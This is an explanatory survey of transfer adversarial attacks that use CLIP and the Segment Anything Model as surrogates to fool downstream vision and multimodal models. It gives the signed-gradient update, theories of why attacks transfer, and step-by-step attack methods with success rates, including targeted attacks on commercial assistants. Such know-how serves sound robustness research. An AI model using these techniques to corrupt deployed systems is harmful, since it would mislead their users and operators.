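# CLIP and the Segment Anything Model as surrogate models for attacking large vision foundation models

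## What are CLIP, SAM and a surrogate attack?

CLIP and the Segment Anything Model (SAM) are computer vision models. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image and a piece of text match. SAM, which Meta released in 2023, outlines whatever object a user points to in an image. Both are vision foundation models, large models trained on broad image data and reused for many tasks. The term also includes multimodal models, which are language models that accept images as well as text, usually through a vision encoder such as CLIP's. An encoder is a network that turns its input into vectors, or lists of numbers.

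A surrogate attack uses one model, the surrogate, to fool another, the victim. The attacker has full access to the surrogate and uses it to compute a small change to an image. The attacker then gives the changed image to the victim, whose internals may be secret. If the victim makes a mistake too, the attack has transferred.

### Perturbations and their budget

A digital image stores each pixel as three colour values (red, green and blue), usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. An adversarial perturbation is a set of small changes to these values, chosen so that a model errs while a person still sees the same picture. Most studies set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the most that any colour value may change. At a budget of 16/255, a colour value of 120 may move only between 104 and 136. The budget does not limit how many values change, so an attack can alter every pixel. *Adversarial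 examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) keeps most of its experiments at 16/255 or below, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

Random noise of the same size does far less damage because the attacker's changes all push the model's output in the same direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed this with a linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, the output grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. No single change exceeds ε, but the total grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 of them.

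### The signed-gradient update

Deep networks are not linear, but over a small enough step they behave almost as if they were. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε. Kurakin and colleagues took many smaller steps and corrected the image after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this procedure under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is:

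$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

- $x$ is the original image and $x^t$ is the image after t steps.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label $y$. The model's weights, $\theta$, stay fixed.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient. For every colour value, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.
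- $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, so that every value moves by the same amount, up or down.
- $\alpha$ is the size of one step.
- $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed one.

If earlier steps have raised the colour value in the example from 120 to 135, and the next step adds 2 to make 137, the projection brings it back to 136. In practice, attackers also keep every value between 0 and 255 so that the image stays valid.

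The finished image is not guaranteed to fool the model, as Kurakin and colleagues point out. But Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that the search is thorough. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses were close together. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients alone is unlikely to do much better. Those tests used small networks and small images.

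As written, the update performs an untargeted attack, which aims to cause any error. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an output, sets the label $y$ to it, and changes the plus sign to a minus so that each step makes that output more likely. Defenders also use the update. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on images they had perturbed this way, and adversarial fine-tuning trains an existing model further on such images until it resists them.

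### White-box, query-based and transfer attacks

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, which is normally the case when the target is a commercial service.

A query-based attack gets around this by sending the victim many slightly different images and using its outputs to guide the attack. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that need the victim's probabilities from methods that need only its top prediction. Both kinds take thousands of queries, which makes them slow and easy to notice. They do work on real services, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes one against Google Cloud Vision, a classifier that Google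 had trained on its own data.

A transfer attack runs the update on a surrogate and applies the result to the victim without using the victim's gradients. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the more practical and stealthy option because the attacker avoids sending many suspicious queries. The drawback is that an image that completely fools the surrogate may have no effect on the victim, because the gradient comes from a different model. Attackers can improve their chances by using one perturbation to attack several surrogates together, known as an ensemble. They can also look for a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern meant to work when added to any image, whereas an ordinary attack computes a new perturbation for each image.

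Studies report results as an attack success rate, the share of attacked images that meet the study's criterion for success. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) counted any wrong label from the victim model as a success in untargeted attacks, but only the attacker's chosen label in targeted attacks. Readers can seldom compare rates from different papers without checking what each paper counted as a success.

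### Early transfer attacks on image classifiers

Researchers noticed transfer as soon as they began to study adversarial images in deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, perturbed pictures of handwritten digits to fool one small model and then fed them to others, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1% depending on the pair. Some of the images also fooled networks trained on a separate set of digits. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack remote services. They sent synthetic inputs to the victim, recorded its labels and trained a substitute model on them. Images perturbed to fool the substitutes also fooled models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google in 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of cases. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the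 result to other kinds of model, including decision trees and support vector machines. In all of this work the researchers had supplied the victim's training data themselves, which made the test easier. Liu and colleagues did without that advantage and attacked large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The victims labelled only 5% to 39% of their untargeted images correctly, but the typical change to a colour value was about 23 out of 255, more than a 16/255 budget would permit. Targeted images almost never kept their target label on a second network until Liu and colleagues attacked an ensemble. Images made that way also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier whose model, training data and list of labels the researchers did not know.

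### How a vision transformer reads an image

The target models in those experiments were mostly convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image. SAM and the most widely used versions of CLIP are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which splits an image into small squares and processes them like words in a sentence.

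The model first cuts an image of H × W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns each patch's values into a vector of fixed length, and the model adds a second learned vector that records the patch's position. The sum is a patch token, which represents that patch in the transformer. The model also puts an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

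The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention lets every token draw information from every other token, and a small network then processes each token separately. A change in one corner of the image can therefore affect the tokens of all the other patches. After the last layer, the class token serves as a summary of the whole image. This summary is an embedding, which is any vector that an encoder produces to represent an image or a text. The names of these models give their size and patch width, so ViT-L/14 is the "Large" vision transformer with 14-pixel patches.

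### CLIP

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce embeddings of the same length, so a photograph and a sentence become points in one shared space. The researchers first trained a model to predict each caption word by word, but it learned slowly, so they switched to the easier task of picking out the text that belongs to each image.

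Training proceeds in batches of N image-text pairs, with N set at 32,768. The model compares every image in the batch with every text, which gives N × N combinations, of which only N are real pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image i and text j, a number that is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss is:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

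The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text for image i among all texts in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for text i. Training raises both, which increases the similarity of real pairs relative to the others. The temperature τ, which the model also learns, sets how sharply the probabilities respond to similarity. At its starting value of 0.07, a text whose similarity to an image is 0.07 higher than another's receives about 2.7 times the probability.

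With this training, CLIP can classify images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognise. A user writes the name of each category as a short text, and CLIP picks the category whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding. On ImageNet, it matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

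CLIP has several successors and rivals. Google's SigLIP replaces the loss above with one that scores each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. EVA-CLIP keeps CLIP's approach but improves the training recipe. Meta's DINOv2 learns from images alone.

### SAM

Unlike CLIP, SAM does segmentation, which means deciding which pixels belong to an object. It outputs a mask, a map of those pixels. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) trained it on 11 million images with 1.1 billion masks. SAM itself generated nearly all of these masks, after earlier rounds of human annotation.

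SAM has an image encoder, a prompt encoder and a mask decoder. The image encoder, by far the largest of the three, is a vision transformer that splits a 1024 by 1024 pixel image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and returns a 64 by 64 grid of vectors, each 256 numbers long. The prompt encoder turns the user's instruction, such as a click or a box drawn around an object, into vectors of the same length. The mask decoder passes information back and forth between the prompt vectors and the image grid, enlarges the grid, and computes the probability that each location belongs to the object. A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM returns three masks for a single click, each with a confidence score.

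SAM's image encoder runs once per image, however many prompts follow, so every mask for that image depends on the same grid of vectors. The decoder needs less than 1% of the encoder's computation.

Meta has extended the model several times. SAM 2 added video, with a memory that tracks objects from frame to frame, according to *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026). *SAM 3* (2025) introduced prompts that name a concept, such as "yellow school bus", or show an example of it, and the model then finds every matching object. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes this as a change from a spatial task to a semantic one, because the result now depends on how well the model connects language with image content. Users must share contact information to download the weights from Meta's *facebook/sam3* page on Hugging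 Face, a site that hosts models. In March 2026 Meta announced SAM 3.1, which handles up to 16 objects in a single pass, according to ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] '샘 3.1' 꺼낸 메타, 멀티모달 승부수…비전 AI '속도·비용' 장벽 낮췄다*.

### Models built on CLIP and SAM

A downstream model is one that a developer builds from a foundation model, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or by using it as a component. Developers often fine-tune SAM. According to Xia and colleagues, the standard practice is to adjust the image encoder to a new domain, such as medical scans, and train the two smaller parts from scratch.

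CLIP more often serves as a component. Huang and colleagues list LLaVA, BLIP2, MiniGPT-4 and Flamingo among the multimodal models that join a CLIP image encoder to a language model. In LLaVA, the encoder turns the image into patch tokens, and a small trained network called the connector converts each token into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model receives these vectors with the user's question and writes an answer. It has no other access to the image, so an error in the patch tokens reaches it directly. CLIP's training loss, however, acts on a single embedding of the whole image, so an attacker who uses CLIP as a surrogate has to decide whether to disturb that embedding or the patch tokens.

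Neither encoder outputs a label to compare with the $y$ in the signed-gradient update, so attackers keep the update but change the loss. In an untargeted attack on CLIP, Huang and colleagues make the perturbed image's embedding as dissimilar as possible to the original's. In a targeted attack, they move the perturbed image's embedding towards that of a chosen text.

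## Why do attackers choose CLIP and SAM as surrogates?

Attackers can download CLIP and SAM, and many other systems contain a copy of one of them. Attacking either model's image encoder requires no labels and no knowledge of how the victim will use the image. The resulting perturbations often also fool models with different weights, and researchers have proposed several explanations for this.

### Practical reasons

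To attack remote services, Papernot and colleagues had to query the victim model and train a substitute on its outputs. An attacker who uses CLIP or SAM as a surrogate can skip both steps. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven transfer attacks on multimodal models, including its own, and all seven use at least one CLIP encoder as a surrogate. Their surrogates range from a single CLIP model to a combination of three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and a small open multimodal model.

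Attackers choose CLIP and SAM as much because other systems reuse them as because they are publicly available. Developers have built systems on CLIP that segment images, detect objects, write captions and answer questions about pictures. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) argue that these systems share weaknesses that anyone can find through the public encoder. Using only CLIP image encoders, they degraded more than 20 models across those four tasks. If the victim model contains an unchanged copy of the surrogate, the attacker already knows what the encoder will output for the perturbed image, and only the later layers are unknown. Fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt SAM, makes the attack harder because it changes the encoder's weights, so its gradients differ from those of the public version.

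The attacker also needs very little information about the task. A conventional attack raises the training loss of a surrogate built for the same task as the victim. To attack a segmentation model this way, the attacker needs another segmentation model and the correct outline of every object in the image. An attack on an encoder needs only the image, because its loss compares the encoder's outputs for the clean and perturbed versions. Hu and colleagues chose this approach because a task-specific loss tends to produce perturbations that work only on that task. SAM's encoder also processes the image before any prompt arrives, so the attacker can disturb its output without knowing where the user will click.

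Finally, both models were trained on very broad data. An ImageNet classifier distinguishes a fixed list of categories, but CLIP's embedding responds to almost anything that people describe in captions, and SAM outlines objects without category labels. This breadth also makes it more likely that the victim model was trained on similar images.

### When a step on the surrogate works on the victim

Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at an image $x$, and $g_v$ the gradient of the victim's loss at the same image. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss is approximately:

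$$L_v(x+\delta) \approx L_v(x) + g_v \cdot \delta$$

The last term multiplies the change in each colour value by the rate at which the victim's loss changes with that value, then adds the products. The attack raises the victim's loss only if this sum is positive.

The attacker cannot compute $g_v$, so the step comes from the surrogate: $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(g_s)$. Substituting this gives:

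$$g_v \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\left(\sum_{\text{signs agree}} |g_{v,i}| - \sum_{\text{signs differ}} |g_{v,i}|\right)$$

A colour value helps the attacker if the surrogate's and victim's gradients have the same sign there, and hurts if the signs differ. The size of the effect depends on the victim's sensitivity to that value. A white-box attacker matches every sign and gets the maximum total effect, $\varepsilon \sum |g_{v,i}|$.

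A linear model with four inputs shows the difference this makes. Its gradient is its list of weights. In the table below, the attacker tries to raise the output by moving each input by 0.1, up or down according to the sign of the surrogate's weight for that input.

| Input | Surrogate's weight | Step | Victim A's weight | Effect on A | Victim B's weight | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
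| 1 | 1 | +0.1 | 0.8 | +0.08 | -0.5 | -0.05 |
| 2 | -2 | -0.1 | -1.5 | +0.15 | -1 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.1 | -0.2 | -0.02 | 1.2 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.1 | 1.2 | +0.12 | -1.5 | -0.15 |
| Total | | | | +0.33 | | +0.02 |

The step raises the surrogate's output by 0.45. A white-box attack could raise A's output by 0.37, and the transferred step achieves 89% of that. A white-box attack could raise B's output slightly more, by 0.42, but the transferred step achieves only 5% of that. A's weights differ in sign from the surrogate's on one input, where A's weight is small, while B's differ in sign on two inputs, including the one where B's weight is largest.

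Real images have far more inputs, so a transferred attack can work with much weaker agreement between the gradients. For example, a colour image might have 150,528 values, with the victim equally sensitive to all of them. If the two gradients agree in sign on just 51% of the values, helpful changes outnumber harmful ones by about 3,010. With random noise of the same size, the difference would typically be about 388 in either direction. The transferred step is therefore nearly eight times as strong as noise, although it achieves only 2% of what a white-box step would.

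An attack succeeds only if the victim's loss rises far enough to change its output. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) showed that if the attacker limits the overall length of the perturbation to ε, instead of limiting each value separately, the loss rises by approximately $\varepsilon \lVert g_v \rVert \cos\theta$, where $g_v$ is the victim's gradient and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. A victim is therefore easier to fool if its gradients are large or point in the same direction as the surrogate's. Tests on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware confirmed that both factors matter.

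Some surrogates also worked better than others in tests, whatever the victim model. If a surrogate's loss varies irregularly from one image to the next, the attack can get stuck at a peak that exists only in that surrogate's loss. Simpler models have smoother losses and usually made better surrogates. The tests used small classifiers, so it is unclear how far this counts against an encoder of CLIP's size.

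### Overlapping adversarial subspaces

The first-order condition describes when a step transfers, but it does not explain why two separately trained models would have similar gradients. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) proposes a geometric explanation in which each model has a large region of perturbations that fool it, extending in many directions, and the regions of different models overlap.

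To measure such a region, they looked for mutually perpendicular perturbations that each raised the loss enough to cause an error. The gradient direction raises the loss most, but a smaller rise is often enough for an attack. If an attack needs only a fraction α of the rise that the gradient direction would give, up to 1/α² perpendicular directions can achieve it, as long as the image has that many dimensions. At α = 0.15, up to 44 directions would work.

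Using two small, fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions per image on the surrogate, about 25 of which also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, only 2 of 15 directions transferred on average, but random mixtures still fooled the victim 63% of the time.

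They also measured how far an image has to move before each model changes its answer, which is the distance to that model's decision boundary. For most pairs of models, the two distances differed by less than either distance itself. An attacker who moves an image well past the surrogate's boundary is therefore likely to cross the victim's too. In one test, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 units away on average, the distance to an adversarially trained victim's boundary differed from that by 0.63, and the perturbation was 5 units long.

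These perturbations were large by current standards. Spread evenly over a 28 × 28 digit, a perturbation of length 5 changes every pixel by about 46 out of 255, while most attacks on CLIP allow 8 or 16. The experiment shows that large overlapping regions can exist, but it is little help in estimating their size in modern encoders. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) concludes that testing a model against every transfer attack may be infeasible, because a developer would have to find all the places where the model's region overlaps with that of any possible surrogate.

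Whether perturbations transfer between models depends on whether the models have learned to use the same patterns. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and perturbations transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then added a signal to two central pixels of each image, with opposite signs in the 3s and matching signs in the 7s. A quadratic model can classify the digits from this signal alone, but a linear model cannot use it. After retraining, both models were still easy to fool, but neither model's perturbations worked on the other.

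### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models do often learn the same patterns, because the patterns are in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = -1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

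$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse its association with the correct class. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that improves accuracy, so models learn both robust and non-robust features.

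To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. Nearly every label then looked wrong to a person. For example, they labelled a picture of a dog "cat" if the classifier now classified it as a cat. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

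On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy when the researchers had picked the wrong classes at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. In a harder version, they always moved each class to the same wrong class, so that everything a person could see in the images pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

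On this account, attacks transfer because two models that learn from similar data will pick up similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that changes those features will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The original classifier's perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images. If this account is right, CLIP would be a good surrogate because its broad training data probably contains many of the features that its victims use.

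Researchers disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of a dataset.

Other work suggests that only some perturbations work by changing features of the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, separate these from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points, and counted a perturbation as using features of the data if the copies also reacted to it.

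At small budgets, a sizeable share of the successful perturbations were bugs, while at larger budgets most used features. Crawford and colleagues also built perturbations designed not to transfer. About 86% of those images returned to their correct label after random cropping, flipping and similar changes, whereas about 95% of ordinary perturbed images kept the attacker's label. If the same holds for larger models, an attacker with a very small budget may succeed on the surrogate through bugs that no other model shares.

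Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) challenge this view more directly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They extracted non-robust features from classifiers trained on labelled images, then trained other kinds of model on them. These included contrastive models, which learn to match two altered versions of the same image, and models that learn to fill in missing patches or remove noise. For each kind, they compared the result with training on normal images. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, non-robust features gave 31% of the normal accuracy, compared with 79% for robust features. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method.

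In their transfer tests, perturbations transferred well between three network designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. The training method may therefore matter more than the architecture when an attacker chooses a surrogate. If so, CLIP would be best suited to attacking models whose encoders also learned by matching images with text, as those of many multimodal models did. This is an extrapolation, because the contrastive models in these tests were small and used no text.

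### Similar internal representations

Another explanation is that the surrogate and target encoders may organise images in similar ways. A perturbation that moves an image to the wrong place in one encoder's representation space may then move it to a similar wrong place in the other's.

Researchers cannot compare the vectors directly, because two encoders may produce vectors of different lengths, and the tenth number in one has no connection with the tenth number in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) solves this by comparing relationships between images. Both encoders process the same n images. Let $X$ hold the first encoder's vectors, one per row, after subtracting the average of each column, and let $Y$ hold the second encoder's. Then:

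$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

The symbol $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An equivalent way to calculate CKA is to make a table for each encoder of the similarity between every pair of images, then take the cosine similarity of the two tables. For example, if both encoders place two images of dogs close together and an image of a truck far away, CKA is high even if their vectors contain different numbers. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling either encoder's vectors does not change it.

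Nie and colleagues used CKA to compare two CLIP encoders with the image encoders of two open multimodal models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. They measured similarity across the last five layers, using 1,000 captioned photographs. Most earlier attacks on multimodal models used only CLIP's last layer, because that is where training aligns images with text. But the similarity between surrogate and victim peaked before the last layer. The larger CLIP encoder, for example, was more like InternVL-3.5 in some of these earlier layers than in the last one. CLIP's image and text encoders were also well aligned across several late layers, and some pairs of earlier layers matched at least as well as the final pair.

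An attack that uses only the last layer may rely too much on details specific to CLIP. Nie and colleagues tested this with targeted attacks on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. An attack counted as successful if the model's caption for the perturbed image was close enough in meaning to its caption for the target image. When the attack already used several text layers, adding late image layers raised the average success rate from 60.7% to 71.2%.

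The improvement fits the explanation but does not prove it. Nie and colleagues measured CKA on LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5, not on the six models they attacked in this test, and using more layers might help only because the attack then depends less on any one of them. CKA also describes how encoders represent clean images, not how they respond to perturbations. In Li and colleagues' experiments, perturbations transferred poorly between encoders trained with different methods, even though all the methods produce useful representations of clean images, so two encoders can both represent images well without sharing the gradients an attacker needs.

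### Surrogate-specific bias

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) measured the gradients themselves. The surrogate was a CLIP model with a vision transformer. The victims were a CLIP model with a convolutional network and two models, ALBEF and TCL, that process image and text together more closely than CLIP does.

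Perturbations were computed on three kinds of input: a real photograph, random noise, and the average of all images in the dataset, which has no clear content. When added to real photographs, all three kinds were fully effective on the surrogate, but those from noise and the average image did much worse on ALBEF and TCL. Perturbations from the real photograph also gave the closest agreement between the surrogate's gradients and those of ALBEF and TCL. With perturbations from noise or the average image, the surrogate's gradients agreed better with those of the other CLIP model than with those of ALBEF or TCL.

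Yu and colleagues conclude that part of the surrogate's gradient reflects the content of the image, which other models also respond to, and part reflects habits of the surrogate and its close relatives. They call the second part surrogate-specific bias and try to remove it. At each step, they compute the usual gradient, $g_m$, and a reference gradient, $g_r$, using a perturbation developed on the average image with a little noise. They then subtract the part of the first that points in the same direction as the second:

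$$d = g_m - \beta \, \frac{\max(g_m \cdot g_r, \, 0)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2} \, g_r$$

The number β sets how much to remove. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the maximum is zero and nothing changes. The attack adds the corrected direction d to the gradient for the image it is perturbing and takes the sign of the sum, as in the ordinary update.

To first order, subtracting a multiple of $g_r$ raises the victim's loss further if $g_v \cdot g_r$ is negative, because the removed part was lowering that loss. If $g_v \cdot g_r$ is positive, the victim responds to that part as the surrogate does, and removing it weakens the attack.

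At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the correction helped most against models that differed from the surrogate. With ALBEF as the surrogate, it raised the success rate from 56.9% to 70.1% on the transformer version of CLIP and from 59.3% to 70.9% on the convolutional version. An attack succeeded if the victim no longer ranked a correct caption first for an image it had previously matched correctly. On TCL, which resembles ALBEF, the rate fell slightly, from 93.3% to 91.9%. Removing too much also hurt the attack, presumably because some of the removed direction was useful.

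With the transformer version of CLIP as the surrogate, the complete attack succeeded on 61.5% of images against ALBEF and 65.0% against TCL. The best earlier method tested reached 51.8% and 50.3%. The new attack also replaces one word of the caption, so changing the image alone would succeed less often.

The gradient measurements also show that an attack can work with very little gradient agreement. Again using ALBEF as the surrogate, Yu and colleagues measured the difference between their final perturbation and the uncorrected one. This difference had a cosine similarity of only about 0.001 with the gradients of the two CLIP victims, but the final perturbation still produced a higher loss than the uncorrected one on 76% of images for one victim and 79% for the other.

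## How is CLIP used to disrupt the systems built on it?

An attacker who only wants a system to fail can use CLIP as the surrogate and alter an image so that the encoder's representation of it moves away from the original, in any direction. Such attacks need no target image or text. The ones described here compute a new perturbation for every image and differ mainly in which of CLIP's internal vectors they disturb.

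### An early attack on CLIP's features

Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, started from the observation that few organisations can afford to train foundation models, and that most users download the same handful. An attacker can therefore make a good guess at the model inside a system. They assumed that the victim uses its foundation model without fine-tuning, with at most a simple classifier on top. Their attack, Away From Start, looks for the perturbation δ that makes the encoder's output $f$ for the perturbed image as dissimilar as possible to its output for the clean one:

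$$\min_{\delta} \; \cos\left(f(x+\delta), f(x)\right)$$

One study tested eight CLIP models at a perturbation budget of 16/255, computing perturbations on one model, the surrogate, and measuring the accuracy of the others. The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. On photographs of pet breeds, perturbations from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 left the other models with an average accuracy of 57.6%, while those from ViT-H/14, a larger open version of CLIP, left 16.4%. An ensemble of ViT-H/14 and the smaller ViT-B/32 cut this to 7.9%, and adding a DINOv2 model cut it to 4.0%. Random noise of the same size had very little effect. The attack also fooled detectors meant to reject images outside the task's categories. At a threshold that accepted 95% of clean pet photographs, 96.2% of those perturbed using the two-model ensemble were rejected.

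Perturbations made with the two CLIP models also worked on encoders trained by other methods. Accuracy fell to 38.1% for a classifier built on DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and to 11.0% for one built on SWAG, which learns from weakly labelled images. This transfer, achieved with a large perturbation budget, contrasts with Li and colleagues' small-scale experiments, in which perturbations transferred poorly between training methods. A surrogate from DINOv2's own family was more effective against the DINOv2 classifier, reducing its accuracy to 3.2%.

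Moving an image's CLIP embedding away from its starting point does not necessarily make it represent a different object. Inkawhich and colleagues used a tool that searches for text matching an image's CLIP embedding. The text for one salamander became a "painting of a cat", but in most cases it still described the original subject, either more vaguely (a hamburger became a sandwich) or with odd textures.

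### Patch Representation Misalignment

Away From Start disturbs only the encoder's final output, and its tests covered only classification. Hu and colleagues wanted perturbations that would also disrupt segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering. Their method, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), disturbs every token in every layer of the encoder:

1. Run the clean image through CLIP's image encoder and record each token after each layer. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers and 197 tokens for a 224 × 224 image, which gives 2,364 vectors.
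2. Add random noise within the budget and run the noisy image through the same encoder. Without the noise, every token would match its clean counterpart perfectly. The similarity would be at its maximum, where the gradient is zero, and the attack could not start.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each token and its clean counterpart, and add up the results.
4. Change the colour values in the direction that lowers this sum, project the image back into the budget, and repeat.

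If $f_l^p$ is the clean vector for token p in layer l, and $f_l'^p$ is the perturbed one, the attack minimises:

$$L_{\mathrm{PRM}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{p} \frac{f_l^p \cdot f_l'^p}{\lVert f_l^p \rVert \, \lVert f_l'^p \rVert}$$

A convolutional encoder has no tokens, so the attack uses the list of values that the network computes for each location in the image.

Hu and colleagues attacked features instead of outputs so that the perturbation would not be tied to one task. They also treated each patch separately, because they could not know which part of the image a victim model would use. A segmentation model, for example, has to label every pixel, so an attack that disrupts only the summary of the whole image may leave most of its labels unchanged.

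They measured direction instead of distance because CLIP's training compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores length. For example, moving a token from (3, 4) to either (6, 8) or (3, −1) covers a distance of 5. The first move only doubles the token's length, so its cosine similarity to the original stays at 1. The second turns it by about 72 degrees and lowers the similarity to 0.32. An attack that maximises distance can use its budget on moves of the first kind, which may change little of what the token represents in CLIP.

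### Results on segmentation, detection, captions and questions

Hu and colleagues computed perturbations at 8/255 on two CLIP encoders, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L. The table gives some of their results. Segmentation scores measure the overlap between predicted and correct regions, detection scores measure average precision, caption scores (CIDEr) measure similarity to human-written captions, and question answering scores measure accuracy.

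| Victim and task | Victim's encoder | Clean score | ViT-B/16 surrogate | ConvNeXt-L surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, segmentation | ViT-B/16 | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| ZegFormer, segmentation | ViT-B/16 | 41.3 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| FC-CLIP, segmentation | ConvNeXt-L | 57.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 |
| Detic, detecting new categories | ViT-B/16 | 27.8 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| CapDec, captions | ResNet-50×4 | 92.4 | 40.6 | 29.7 |
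| LLaVA, captions | ViT-L/14 | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA, questions | ViT-L/14 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

The attacks reduced segmentation and detection scores most. Those made with the ViT-B/16 surrogate cut scores to about a quarter of normal on average across all the segmentation models. The best attack on the six detectors cut scores to 29% of normal for categories in their training data and 14% for new ones. The difference is probably because detectors rely on CLIP's general knowledge to recognise categories they were not trained on. Question answering was least affected, keeping about 67% of its normal accuracy. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models often guess the answer from the wording of the question, so they depend less on the image.

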